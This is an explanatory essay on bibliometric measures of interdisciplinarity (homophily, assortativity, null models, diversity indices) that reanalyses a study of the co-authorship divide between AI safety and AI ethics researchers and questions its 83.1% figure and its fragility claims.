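# Bibliometric evidence on cross-disciplinary integration in AI safety research

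## What is counted, and how

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications, including their authors, references and words. A few researchers have applied it to work on the risks and harms of AI, where several disciplines deal with overlapping problems and often distrust one another's priorities. They count who writes papers with whom, who cites whom, and which topics appear in more than one discipline.

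The evidence covers four bodies of work. Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems robust, controllable, interpretable and aligned with intended goals. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the danger of machines far more capable than people, and to the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned that worry into five engineering problems. AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of AI. It grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science, and much of it appears at the FAccT and AIES conferences. AI governance covers the laws, institutions and policies that direct how people develop and use AI. The economics of AI covers its effects on growth, jobs and markets, and the incentives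 of the firms that build it.

People care whether AI safety and AI ethics research connect because the problems overlap more than the communities seem to. For example, safety researchers working on interpretability and ethics researchers working on transparency are both trying to see inside opaque systems. Roytburg and Miller fear that the split will carry over into benchmarks and policy. They also report that criticisms of each field keep the two apart. Critics of safety research say its focus on remote catastrophes draws money and talent away from people whom AI harms now, while critics of ethics research say its recommendations are hard for engineers to implement. Still, a low count of connections is not a fault in itself. Rafols and Meyer (2009), in *Diversity and network coherence as indicators of interdisciplinarity*, knew of plenty of anecdotes but no systematic evidence that more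 interdisciplinary research is better.

### Integration and contact

*How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (Sudharsan, Leto and Pacheco, 2026) starts from the US National Academies' definition of interdisciplinary research as work that integrates "concepts, perspectives, theories, methods, and data from two or more bodies of specialized knowledge". Integration therefore means combining concepts, methods or data from two or more disciplines in one piece of work, while contact means any engagement between disciplines that falls short of this.

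A paper on training language models from human ratings has only contact with philosophy if it mentions a philosopher of autonomy in its opening paragraph and never returns to her. A second paper on the same topic integrates social choice theory if it uses a voting rule from that field to combine the ratings of people who disagree, because its method would be different without the rule. Each paper has one outside reference, so a count of references scores them the same. Sudharsan and colleagues criticize the usual indicators for this reason, noting that a paper can cite many disciplines in its introduction without building on any of them.

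Rafols and Meyer treat integration as a process in which bodies of research that had little to do with each other become related. The ideal measure would therefore track change over time, but most of the measures below show only the level of contact.

### What a researcher did to create the link

In a co-authorship network, a link joins any two people who have written a paper together. Forming a link takes effort, since both people had to agree on a text and sign it. Newman, in *Who is the best connected scientist?*, built such networks for physics, biomedicine and computer science, and thought it fair to assume that most pairs of co-authors know each other. Very large teams are the exception. Over five years, the average author in a high-energy physics database had 173 collaborators, compared with fewer than four in a computer science database. Part of the gap arises because a paper with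 n authors creates n(n − 1)/2 links, or 3 links for three authors and 435 for thirty. A thirty-author paper can therefore count for more than a hundred three-author papers, unless the analyst gives its links less weight.

Author counts also depend on how names are matched. Newman counted 1.09 million authors in the biomedical database when he matched them by surname and first initial, and 1.52 million when he used all initials. The first method merges different people, while the second splits one person into several. Merging is a particular problem in studies of disciplines, because a safety researcher and an ethicist who share a surname and first initial are counted as one author working in both fields.

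A citation records that an author put someone else's paper on a reference list. It takes little effort and runs in one direction, and the cited author may never learn of it. Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship for similar reasons, calling citations noisy and an imperfect signal of how readers received a work. But co-authorship misses influence that does not lead to joint papers. If a safety researcher reads ethics papers closely for years and lets them change her work, a co-authorship network will not show it unless she writes with their authors.

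Topic overlap measures shared vocabulary. Two groups can write about the same subject without knowing about each other, so this overlap is evidence of shared subject matter but very little evidence of contact. Topic overlap can also understate what two communities have in common when they use different names for the same problem.

### A network of ten authors

Take ten invented authors. A, B, C, D, E and F work on safety; W, X, Y and Z work on ethics. Twelve pairs have written together:

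- within safety: A–B, A–C, B–C, C–D, D–E, D–F
- within ethics: W–X, W–Y, X–Y, Y–Z
- across the line: D–W, D–X

Homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group. Ten of the twelve do, so H = 10/12, or 83%. That sounds like a wall between the two groups, but the figure has no meaning until one knows what chance would produce. If authors paired up without regard to group, the expected share would be the sum of the squared group shares:

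$$H_0 = \sum_g q_g^2$$

where $q_g$ is the fraction of authors in group g. Here that is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Now imagine a field of 90% safety and 10% ethics authors. Its chance level is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and an observed 83% would show next to nothing. The same caution applies to any raw share, including the 83.1% that Roytburg and Miller report for safety and ethics.

The assortativity coefficient puts the observed share and the chance level into one number. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defines it, for a network whose links have no direction, as

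$$r = \frac{\sum_i e_{ii} - \sum_i a_i^2}{1 - \sum_i a_i^2}$$

Here $e_{ii}$ is the fraction of links that stay inside group i, and $a_i$ is the fraction of all link ends that attach to members of group i. Counting link ends instead of authors accounts for some authors having more co-authors than others. The twelve links have 24 ends, of which 14 belong to safety authors and 10 to ethics authors. The chance level is (14/24)² + (10/24)² = 0.514, so r = (0.833 − 0.514)/(1 − 0.514) = 0.66. A value of 0 means random mixing, and 1 means that no link connects the two groups.

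Newman's own example shows why the correction matters. In data on sexual partnerships in San Francisco, both partners belonged to the same one of four racial groups in about 74% of couples, well below 83%. But with four groups, chance alone would give only about 31%, so r is 0.62, close to the value for the ten authors.

Some studies count pairs of co-authors paper by paper, without matching authors across papers, while others first build a network. In *On the relationship between set-based and network-based measures of gender homophily*, Wang and Erosheva (2016) proved that the two approaches give the same coefficient, r, if the links are weighted correctly. A bigger problem is that r is an average, so it can hide local differences. *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017) presents five networks of 40 nodes and 160 links, all with r = 0, whose local patterns differ widely. A field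 could likewise have a middling r overall even if its groups mix thoroughly in one part and not at all in another.

The next measure is distance, the smallest number of links between two authors. One shortest path from A to Z is A–C–D–W–Y–Z, which has five steps (X could replace W). On average, two safety authors are 1.87 steps apart, two ethics authors 1.33, and a safety and an ethics author 2.92. Roytburg and Miller calculate the gap between the groups by subtracting the mean of the two within-group averages from the cross-group average. For the ten authors, the gap is 2.92 − 1.60 = 1.32 steps. They also compute a weighted version, in which the length of a link is one divided by the number of joint papers, so frequent collaborators count as closer.

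The average distance between authors leaves out pairs with no path between them. Newman mentions the mathematician Lucien Godeaux, who wrote 644 papers, 643 of them alone, and has no finite Erdős number. If many ethics authors had no path to safety authors, the average would leave them out, and the share of pairs with a path would be a better measure.

Betweenness centrality measures how much of the traffic passes through one person:

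$$B(v) = \sum_{s<t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

The sum runs over all pairs of authors s and t other than v. $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths between s and t, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those paths that go through v. D scores 27 out of a possible 36. C scores 14, Y scores 8, and W and X score 6 each, because the routes from the safety authors to Y and Z split evenly between W and X. The other five authors score zero.

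D is the bridge author in this small network because, without D, no path connects a safety author to an ethics author. C has a betweenness score of 14 but has never written with anyone in ethics. That score comes from C's position between A and B on one side and everyone else on the other, so a high betweenness score does not necessarily mean work across disciplines. To avoid this problem, Roytburg and Miller look only at shortest paths between the two groups and compute the fraction that pass through a set of top-ranked authors, which they call bridge concentration.

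### Shuffled labels and rewired links

A null model is a randomised version of the data that shows what a measure would be if the pattern of interest were absent. *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues, 2016) dates the idea in network research to 1938, when Jacob Moreno and Helen Jennings asked 26 girls at a New York training school whom they wanted to eat with, and compared the answers with seven diagrams they had randomised by hand.

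Shuffling labels randomly reassigns the group names among authors while keeping every link, each author's number of co-authors and the size of each group fixed. With ten authors, there are only 210 ways to assign the four ethics labels, so every arrangement can be checked. On average, 5.6 of the twelve links fall inside a group, or 47%. This is slightly below the 52% from squared shares because nobody can be their own co-author, a difference that vanishes in large networks. Only four of the 210 arrangements, including the real one, have ten or more links inside groups. This gives p = 4/210, or about 0.02, so the separation is unlikely to be due to chance.

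Rewiring does the reverse, moving the links while each author keeps the same label and number of co-authors. *Testing Central Structure for Complex Networks* (2026) gives the rule, a double-edge swap, which replaces two links {u, v} and {x, y} with {u, y} and {x, v}, provided that this doesn't link anyone to themselves or duplicate an existing link. For example, swapping A–B and X–Y gives A–Y and X–B. All four people still have as many co-authors as before, but two links that were within groups now connect different groups, and homophily falls from 83% to 67%. After many such swaps, the only structure left is how many co-authors each person has.

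Fosdick and colleagues point out that almost any real network looks highly structured next to a purely random one, so scattering twelve links at random among the ten authors would make the test too easy to pass. They also show that small decisions matter. In three data sets, the conclusions changed depending on whether the randomised network could contain repeated links between the same two people. That choice also arises here, because co-authors may write together several times.

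Researchers often give the result as a z-score, the difference between the observed value and the random networks' average, divided by their standard deviation. *Gender disparities in the dissemination and acquisition of scientific knowledge* (2024) does this for physicists, with 100 rewired networks for each year.

A finding can depend on the comparison used. Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues (2026), in *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities*, shuffled labels 1,000 times over a network of US computer science faculty and found that neither men nor women co-wrote papers with their own gender more often than expected by chance. Some earlier studies had found such a preference among men. Barnes and colleagues suggest that those studies may not have properly controlled for network structure, though they allow that computer science may differ from other fields.

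Neither null model identifies the cause. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Gender-based homophily in collaborations across a heterogeneous scholarly landscape*, show how a third factor can produce homophily that looks like a preference. They construct two fields of four papers each, in which authors do not favour their own gender. The coefficients within the fields are about −0.18 and −0.13, where random pairing would give about −0.08 and −0.13. Pooling the eight papers raises the coefficient to 0.45, because one field has many more women than the other and people write within their field. Instead of shuffling authorships freely, Wang and colleagues move them only within a narrow specialty or, rarely, into a neighbouring one. Across the 252,413 JSTOR papers they studied, the observed coefficient was 0.11, and this stricter shuffle alone produced 0.05.

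Similarly, if AI researchers who work on language lean towards ethics and those who work on reinforcement learning lean towards safety, some of the separation between safety and ethics is the ordinary separation between two technical specialties. Shuffling labels across the whole network cannot distinguish this from a separation specific to safety and ethics.

### Counting citations against expectation

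For citations the equivalent of homophily is propensity, the observed number of links from one group to another divided by the expected number:

$$P_{s \to t} = \frac{O_{st}}{O_s \cdot n_t / N}$$

$O_{st}$ is the number of citations from group s to group t, $O_s$ is the total number of citations that s makes within the corpus (the set of papers under study), and $n_t/N$ is the share of the corpus that belongs to t. If a corpus has 600 safety papers and 400 ethics papers, and the safety papers make 2,000 citations, random citing would send 800 of them to ethics and 1,200 to safety. If 300 actually go to ethics and 1,700 to safety, the propensity from safety to ethics is 300/800 ≈ 0.38, and from safety to itself 1,700/1,200 ≈ 1.42.

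The maximum within-group figure depends on group size. It would be 1.67 if safety papers cited only safety papers and 2.5 if ethics papers cited only ethics papers, so one cannot rank the fields by insularity from these figures alone. The baseline is also crude, since it treats every paper, famous or obscure, as equally likely to be cited.

Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Research Evolve?*, computed propensities for three neighbouring parts of AI research. In real citations from 2022 to 2024, language processing, machine learning and computer vision papers each cited their own field about twice as often as expected. Vision papers cited language papers at 0.11 times the expected rate and machine-learning papers at 1.12 times. In a second graph, inferred from extracted claims and similar abstracts, the vision-to-machine-learning figure was 0.86, so whether it falls above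 or below chance depends on what counts as a link. Because even technical fields of AI cite their own papers disproportionately, a low figure between safety and ethics does not necessarily indicate hostility.

### Diversity of a reference list

Propensity deals with groups of papers. To describe a single paper, bibliometricians often score the mix of disciplines in its references with Rao–Stirling diversity:

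$$\Delta = \sum_{i \neq j} p_i \, p_j \, d_{ij}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of references that belong to discipline i and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between disciplines i and j, from 0 to 1. According to *Journal Maps, Interactive Overlays, and the Measurement of Interdisciplinarity* (2013), Rao proposed the formula in 1982 for mathematical biology, and Stirling recommended it in 2007 for the study of science and technology. The score rises with the number of disciplines, the evenness of their shares and the distance between them.

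Here are two invented papers. Each takes half its references from computer science, 30% from a second discipline and 20% from a third.

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Second discipline (30%) | statistics | philosophy |
| Third discipline (20%) | electrical engineering | law |
| Distance, computer science to second | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Distance, computer science to third | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Distance, second to third | 0.3 | 0.5 |
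| Rao–Stirling diversity | 0.14 | 0.48 |

For Paper 1 the sum is 2 × (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.136. The sum is multiplied by 2 because the formula counts each pair in both orders; counting each pair once would halve the score. For Paper 2 the sum is 2 × (0.12 + 0.09 + 0.03) = 0.48. If every distance were 1, both papers would score 0.62, their value on the older Simpson index of diversity, so the difference between their scores comes entirely from the distances.

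The analyst must choose how to measure the distances between fields. A common method takes one minus the cosine of the angle between two fields' citation patterns, so that fields with similar patterns are close together. Another measures distance on a map of journals. Rafols and Meyer call the choice inevitably value-laden. The general form of the index in *Interdisciplinarity as Diversity in Citation Patterns among Journals* (2018) also requires value-laden choices, because the analyst sets the powers to which shares and distances are raised, to give more weight to large disciplines or to remote ones. Including distance has a clear advantage for a young field with unsettled categories. If a database splits off a new category that hardly differs from an old one, the distance between them is near zero and the score barely changes.

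Researchers still dispute whether the score is a valid measure of interdisciplinarity. *Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* (2018), for example, questions whether a two-factor formula can cover three concepts.

Rafols and Meyer pair diversity with coherence, which is how closely the items on a reference list are related to each other. They treat two references as similar when both cite the same earlier works. Low diversity with high coherence is typical of ordinary specialised research. High diversity with high coherence suggests that the paper belongs to an existing interdisciplinary specialty. High diversity with low coherence is the combination to look for, because it means the paper brings together previously unconnected works from different disciplines, though Rafols and Meyer call this only "a potential instance" of integration.

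### Topics and distances between texts

A topic model groups papers by the words or meanings they share, without predefined categories. In the classic version, a topic is a list of words with probabilities, and each paper is a mixture of topics. The algorithm starts from a guess and adjusts the topics and mixtures until they reproduce the words in the papers as closely as they can. One topic might give high probability to "reward", "policy" and "agent", another to "fairness", "group" and "bias", and a paper might be 70% the first and 30% the second. The analyst chooses the number of topics and usually names them, and both choices affect the result. The number of topics changes how much two literatures appear to overlap. With five topics, safety and ethics papers may share one called "trustworthy AI", while with fifty, the same papers may fall into separate groups.

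Embedding similarity starts from a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, a vector, placed so that texts of similar meaning lie near each other. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine of the vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1) is 0.8, and vectors with identical directions have a cosine of 1. Real vectors have hundreds of entries. Muntakim and colleagues used SPECTER2, a model made for scientific papers, and sorted the vectors into 30 clusters to serve as topics. For some types of link, they required a cosine of at least 0.92 between two abstracts. They also tested whether a classifier could use the vectors alone to identify how two connected papers were related, such as whether one addressed a limitation of the other or disputed its claims. It recognised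 two of the six relations reasonably well and the other four hardly at all. Similar vectors therefore show that two papers are about similar things, but provide very little information about how one paper used the other.

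## Co-authorship between safety and ethics researchers

Roytburg and Miller counted joint papers across AI safety and AI ethics and found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. They presented this as the first large-scale quantitative evidence of a schism between the two fields. They released the study in December 2025, and a slightly revised version appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI).

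The study counts joint papers because citations are noisy, co-authors engage fully with each other's research, and AI research is collaborative enough to suit the method. Its corpus has 3.2 authors for every paper.

### From 102,329 papers to 4,564 authors

Roytburg and Miller collected the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. Four are general machine-learning conferences, five publish language-processing research in the ACL Anthology archive, and three specialise in ethics or safety: FAccT, AIES and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML were not yet out. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they have not passed peer review and many reappear later as conference papers. Finding every relevant preprint would also have meant following links from paper to paper, which would have distorted a study of links.

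| Source | Papers collected | After keyword filter | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL Anthology | 52,604 | 6,174 | 2,156 |
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,970 | 1,038 |
| FAccT | 890 | 843 | 814 |
| AAAI | 14,137 | 1,022 | 779 |
| ICLR | 10,599 | 613 | 602 |
| AIES | 583 | 560 | 535 |
| ICML | 7,979 | 449 | 406 |
| SaTML | 130 | 115 | 112 |

Roytburg and Miller first filtered papers by searching for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, which they took by hand from surveys of each field. On a test set of 225 papers, this filter caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false positive rates were 41% and 56%. They therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the main topic of each paper with at least one keyword as AI safety, AI ethics or neither, based on its title and abstract. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

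Two annotators checked 120 of the model's decisions. They agreed with each other on 111, and one agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113. Roytburg and Miller report the annotators' agreement with each other as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but that is the raw rate of agreement (111/120). Kappa would be lower because it corrects for agreement expected by chance. Still, the model seems to have been good at removing irrelevant papers.

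The network also depends on whether each paper counts as safety or ethics. Roytburg and Miller used the keywords again to decide this, scoring each paper by its safety keyword matches divided by its total keyword matches. Papers that scored 1 were classified as pure safety, those that scored 0 as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones.

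Some of these labels depend on word choice. "Explainability" and "interpretability" are on the safety list, while "transparency" is on the ethics list. Two papers on why a credit-scoring model is hard to understand could be labeled differently because one uses "interpretability" and the other uses "transparency".

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) defines "safety" more narrowly, as research on highly capable systems, such as work on alignment, misuse or loss of control. Silva puts research on the robustness and explanation of narrower models in a separate class. Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include "AI robustness" and "explainability", so some of the papers they counted as safety may belong in that class. Part of the gap they measured could then be between ethics and ordinary reliability research.

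Roytburg and Miller labelled each author by applying the same calculation to that author's papers. They then dropped everyone with only one paper in the corpus, because the network would otherwise be too sparse and the results would depend on how many one-paper authors each field had. Of the 4,564 authors who remained, 1,233 (27%) were pure safety, 1,003 (22%) pure ethics and 2,328 (51%) mixed.

### How the mixed authors enter the 83.1%

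In this network, 83.1% of links joined two authors from the same community. Among links involving a safety author, 73.5% went to another safety author, and among links involving an ethics author, 68.2% went to another ethics author. Both figures are lower than the overall figure because a link between the communities is counted in both communities' figures but only once in the total. The ten invented authors show the same pattern. Of the 8 links involving safety authors, 6 stay within safety (75%), 4 of the 6 involving ethics authors stay within ethics (67%), and 10 of all 12 stay within a group (83%).

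Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". But more than half the authors in the network are mixed, and Roytburg and Miller don't explain in the text how they counted them. The appendix has a heading for homophily with nothing under it. The published version gives a public URL for the code and data, where readers could look for the counting rule.

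The percentages themselves narrow down the possibilities. Suppose every link is of one of three kinds: safety–safety, ethics–ethics or safety–ethics. Then the overall homophily H and the two community figures, $h_S$ and $h_E$, must satisfy

$$\frac{H}{1-H} = \frac{h_S}{1-h_S} + \frac{h_E}{1-h_E}$$

For the reported figures, the left side is 0.831/0.169 = 4.92 and the right side is 2.77 + 2.14 = 4.91. The relation also holds, within rounding, for every other set of homophily figures in the study, so there appear to have been only two groups.

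Leaving out the mixed authors would also give two groups, but homophily would then be 100%, because an author with only safety papers cannot have written a paper with an author who has only ethics papers.

The most likely explanation for the 83.1% figure is that Roytburg and Miller assigned each mixed author to the nearer community, perhaps by whether the author's score was above or below one half. The figure could instead include only links between two pure authors of the same kind, with every link involving a mixed author counted as a crossing. Pure authors would then need to have, on average, at least five times as many links as mixed authors. That is very unlikely, because people with more papers are more likely to be mixed and usually have more co-authors.

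### Comparing 83.1% with chance

Because there are only two groups, the reported percentages are enough to calculate the share of links that would fall within a community under random mixing. Cross-community links make up 16.9% of the total, safety–safety links 46.9% and ethics–ethics links 36.2%. Safety authors therefore account for 55.3% of link ends and ethics authors for 44.7%, so random mixing would put about 51% of links within a community (0.553² + 0.447² = 0.506). Calculating from the sizes of the two pure groups gives the same result.

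Newman's assortativity coefficient is then (0.831 − 0.506)/(1 − 0.506) = 0.66. If the mixed authors had formed a third group, the chance level would have been 0.27² + 0.22² + 0.51² = 0.38, further below the same 83.1%.

Random mixing alone would give 38% for the safety figure and 29% for the ethics figure. The observed values are 35 and 39 points higher, so the lower ethics figure is not evidence that ethics researchers are more open to outsiders.

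Comparisons with other fields need the same correction. *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* (2022) shows that common homophily measures cannot be compared across datasets, and recommends an adjusted one. In *Closing the Gap*, a blog post about the schism, bradleclerc compares the 83.1% with an analysis of Brazilian science in which 64.8% of collaborations stayed within a discipline, but acknowledges that the numbers aren't directly comparable. The difference may be mostly due to the number of groups. If Brazilian science had eight disciplines of equal size, for instance, 12.5% of collaborations would stay within a discipline by chance, and a homophily of 64.8% would correspond to a coefficient of 0.60, not far from 0.66.

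### Labels that come from shared papers

The 83.1% figure has a more basic problem. The co-authorship links and the researchers' field labels come from the same papers, so co-authors tend to get the same label whether or not they prefer to work within their own field.

Suppose Ana has written only about safety and Bea only about ethics. If they write a paper together, at least one of them becomes a mixed author. Bea does if the paper matches only safety keywords, Ana does if it matches only ethics keywords, and both do if it matches both. Assigning mixed authors to the nearer community restores some crossings between the communities. If Bea already has five ethics papers, one safety paper leaves her on the ethics side, and her link to Ana counts as a crossing. But if she has only one earlier paper, her score is exactly one half, and the result depends on the tie-breaking rule.

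To see how much homophily this can produce on its own, suppose that everyone in a large field writes three papers, each with a different co-author, and that a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. We assign each author to the community, safety or ethics, that matches at least two of their papers.

Take two authors whose joint paper turned out to be about safety. Each of them will be a safety author unless both of their other papers are about ethics, which has a probability of 1/4. Each is therefore a safety author with probability 3/4, and the probability that they have the same label is

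$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2 = 0.625$$

Homophily is 62.5%, although nobody in this field chose a partner or a subject by community. Chance, as calculated from the group sizes, would be 50%. The effect gets stronger when people have fewer papers or keep the same partners:

| Papers per author | Papers shared with the partner | Homophily from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
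| 5 | 1 | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |

The real corpus grew from 510 papers in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, so it probably contains many newcomers with only two or three papers each. The proper baseline for the 83.1% is therefore probably well above 51%, though the published figures don't show how far above.

Neither of the study's null models deals with this. Roytburg and Miller shuffled labels among authors in one and rewired the links between authors in the other, and the observed homophily was far above both (p well below 0.01). But both procedures break the connection between an author's label and the papers that produced it, so homophily in the coin-toss field would also test as "significant" if the field were large enough. A better test would keep the record of who wrote which paper, shuffle the labels among the papers, and recalculate each author's label.

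*Estimating Homophily in Social Networks Using Dyadic Predictions* (Berry, Sirianni and colleagues, 2021) shows that when researchers calculate homophily from predictions of each person's group, the result is biased if errors for linked people tend to go in the same direction. Keyword labels can cause this bias. If an interpretability paper is labelled as ethics because its abstract uses the word "transparency", the error shifts the classification of all its authors towards ethics and looks like homophily.

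Homophily estimates can be biased even when individual labels are accurate. In simulations, Berry and colleagues built two models that classified individuals almost equally well but had average homophily biases of 2.5% and 7.5%. They recommend drawing a random sample of links and predicting the category of each pair directly. For co-authors, another option would be to label each person using only the papers they wrote without the other. In the coin-toss field, this would bring homophily back down to 50%.

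### The same comparison with papers

Roytburg and Miller also built a network that links two papers if they share an author. Homophily in this network was 71.2%. The network avoids most of the circularity because a paper's label comes from its own text, not from the papers it is linked to.

The figures for the paper network fit the two-group relation too, so the same calculation gives its chance level and coefficient:

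| Network | Observed homophily | Chance level | Coefficient r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 83.1% | 51% | 0.66 |
| Papers | 71.2% | 52% | 0.40 |

Roytburg and Miller attribute the lower figure for papers to a few bridge authors who connect the two literatures while researchers remain segregated. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is how authors were labelled. Averaging over an author's papers hides crossings between the fields, and co-authors get more similar labels because their shared papers count toward both.

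The paper network instead measures whether researchers who have written on one side tend to stay there for their next paper. The coefficient of 0.40 indicates a clear tendency to stay, but the separation is far from complete. One weakness is that prolific authors dominate the count, because someone with 20 papers creates 190 links while someone with two creates only one. If prolific authors cross between sides more often, 0.40 will understate the separation among everyone else.

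The number of mixed authors supports the same reading. Among authors with two or more papers, 51% were mixed, meaning that they used the vocabulary of both fields. If papers were labelled at random in their actual proportions, 59% of authors with two papers would be mixed, and 81% of those with three, so authors do specialise. Mixed papers alone are unlikely to account for so many mixed authors, because they make up only 9.5% of the corpus, and at that rate an author would need about seven papers to have an even chance of having written one. Many of these authors must have written some papers on each side, unless the keywords misclassified their papers.

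Some of the specialisation may arise because people who attend different conferences meet different collaborators. FAccT and AIES supply 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, which could be as many as 46% of the pure ethics papers, while SaTML supplies 112. Roytburg and Miller shuffled labels across papers from all the conferences. Shuffling only among papers from the same conference would separate the effect of conference attendance from a divide between the safety and ethics communities.

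### Paths through the best-connected authors

The study's second main claim is that the connection between the fields depends on very few people. To measure this dependence, Roytburg and Miller ranked authors by number of co-authors and compared the result with those obtained by shuffling the labels and by rewiring the links.

| Share of safety–ethics shortest paths | Observed | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
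|---|---|---|---|
| Through the top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Through the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

When the "safety" and "ethics" labels are shuffled, so that the groups are arbitrary, 52.9% of the paths between them still run through the top 1%, compared with 58.0% under the real labels. Most of the concentration is therefore a property of the whole co-authorship network, in which a few people with many collaborators lie on a large share of all short paths. About five points of the 58.0%, and less than two points of the 88.1%, are specific to the division between safety and ethics. Both differences are statistically significant but small.

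Treating two people with the same name as one author could add to the concentration by creating false links between safety and ethics research. Roytburg and Miller combined records from two bibliographic databases and don't describe how they decided that two records belonged to the same person.

The abstract and the results section also differ on what was counted. In the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of "bridging connections", while in the results section, 5% of authors account for 88.1% of shortest paths. A shortest path usually has several links, so a share of paths is not the same as a share of connections. Roytburg and Miller kept "papers" in the final abstract, and the removal experiment suggests that it could be right.

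### What removing 100 authors shows

Roytburg and Miller removed the best-connected authors 50 at a time and recalculated the share of paths that ran through the original top 1% and 5% of authors.

| Removed | Top 1%, observed | Top 1%, shuffled | Top 1%, rewired | Top 5%, observed | Top 5%, shuffled | Top 5%, rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
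| 50 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 150 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 59.8% | 28.9% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

They conclude that the exchange between safety and ethics is extremely fragile, because the central paths "vanish entirely" after 100 removals. bradleclerc took this to mean that removing the top 1% leaves no connection between the two communities.

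The figure is zero simply because no path can go through the top 1% of the 4,564 authors (46 people) once they have all been removed. It is therefore zero in both null models as well, and doesn't show whether safety and ethics authors can still reach each other by other routes.

The 13.2% that remains after 50 removals is puzzling because 50 is more than 46. One percent of the 6,442 papers would be 64, leaving 14 after 50 removals and none after 100. The abstract's "papers" may therefore be correct, but Roytburg and Miller may instead have ranked the list and the removals by different measures.

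The top 5% gives a fairer test. Roytburg and Miller write that the observed decline far outpaces the decline in the null models, but their figures show a smaller decline than in either null model. After 200 removals, the observed share is 58% of its starting value, compared with 55% for shuffled labels and 24% for rewired links. A falling share also isn't necessarily a sign of fragility. If it is a share of the paths that still exist, a decline means that a larger proportion of them now run through other people, as one would expect in a network with many detours.

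To establish fragility, one would need to know what share of safety–ethics pairs still have any path between them after the removals, and whether that share falls faster than for arbitrary groups of the same size. Roytburg and Miller write that overall connectivity "plummets", but they don't give figures for it.

Removing 400 authors with many collaborators raised homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%, which raises the coefficient from 0.66 to 0.81. This fits the idea that well-connected authors account for much of the collaboration between safety and ethics researchers. But the labelling would also produce a rise by itself, because removing these authors tends to leave people with few papers, and the fewer papers two co-authors have, the more likely their joint work is to give them the same label.

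In the paper network, the same procedure increased homophily among safety papers from 46.5% to 62.0%. Roytburg and Miller infer that the diversity of safety research is concentrated in a few hub papers. However, the removals also raised safety's share of link ends from 39% to 54%. With random mixing, that shift alone would have increased homophily among safety papers from about 25% to 37%. The shift accounts for most of the 15-point rise and explains why homophily among ethics papers fell from 61.6% to 56.7%.

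### Reaching someone in five steps

Another way to measure separation is to ask how many pairs of authors can reach each other within a given number of links. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% in networks with shuffled labels (p < 0.001). The full figures are less clear-cut:

| Steps | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
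|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At three co-authorship steps, cross-community pairs are the least connected. At five, an ethics author is slightly more likely to reach a random safety author than a random ethics author, and at seven the difference is larger, because ethics authors are only loosely connected to each other. The gap between cross-community pairs and the average of the two communities is significant at three and five steps but not at seven.

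The 21.5% expected from shuffled labels may be too high. When labels are shuffled, a safety–ethics pair is a random pair, so the expected figure is the average over all pairs. Weighting the five-step figures by the sizes of the two pure groups gives about 18.6%, which would reduce the shortfall from 4.6 points to 1.7. The shuffle may have given a higher figure because it also assigned safety and ethics labels to mixed authors, who probably have more papers and so more routes to other people.

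Path lengths also suggest a slight separation between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller counted frequent collaborators as closer together and found that 80% of safety–safety pairs lay within a distance of 6.0, whereas reaching 80% of safety–ethics pairs required a longer path. They acknowledge that the average lengths are similar and describe the effect as a subtle but persistent friction. Together with the three-step figures, this suggests that safety and ethics authors are somewhat less likely to be near each other in the network, but it does not show that the two groups are isolated from each other.

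### Limits and causes

Roytburg and Miller acknowledge several limits. Their sample of twelve conferences excludes journals, company reports, preprints and anything published before 2020. Other definitions of safety and ethics could change the numbers. The network omits authors with a single paper, so it provides less information about newcomers. They also acknowledge that joint papers do not capture how researchers influence each other through reading, so the study measures social and institutional separation and not necessarily a lack of shared ideas.

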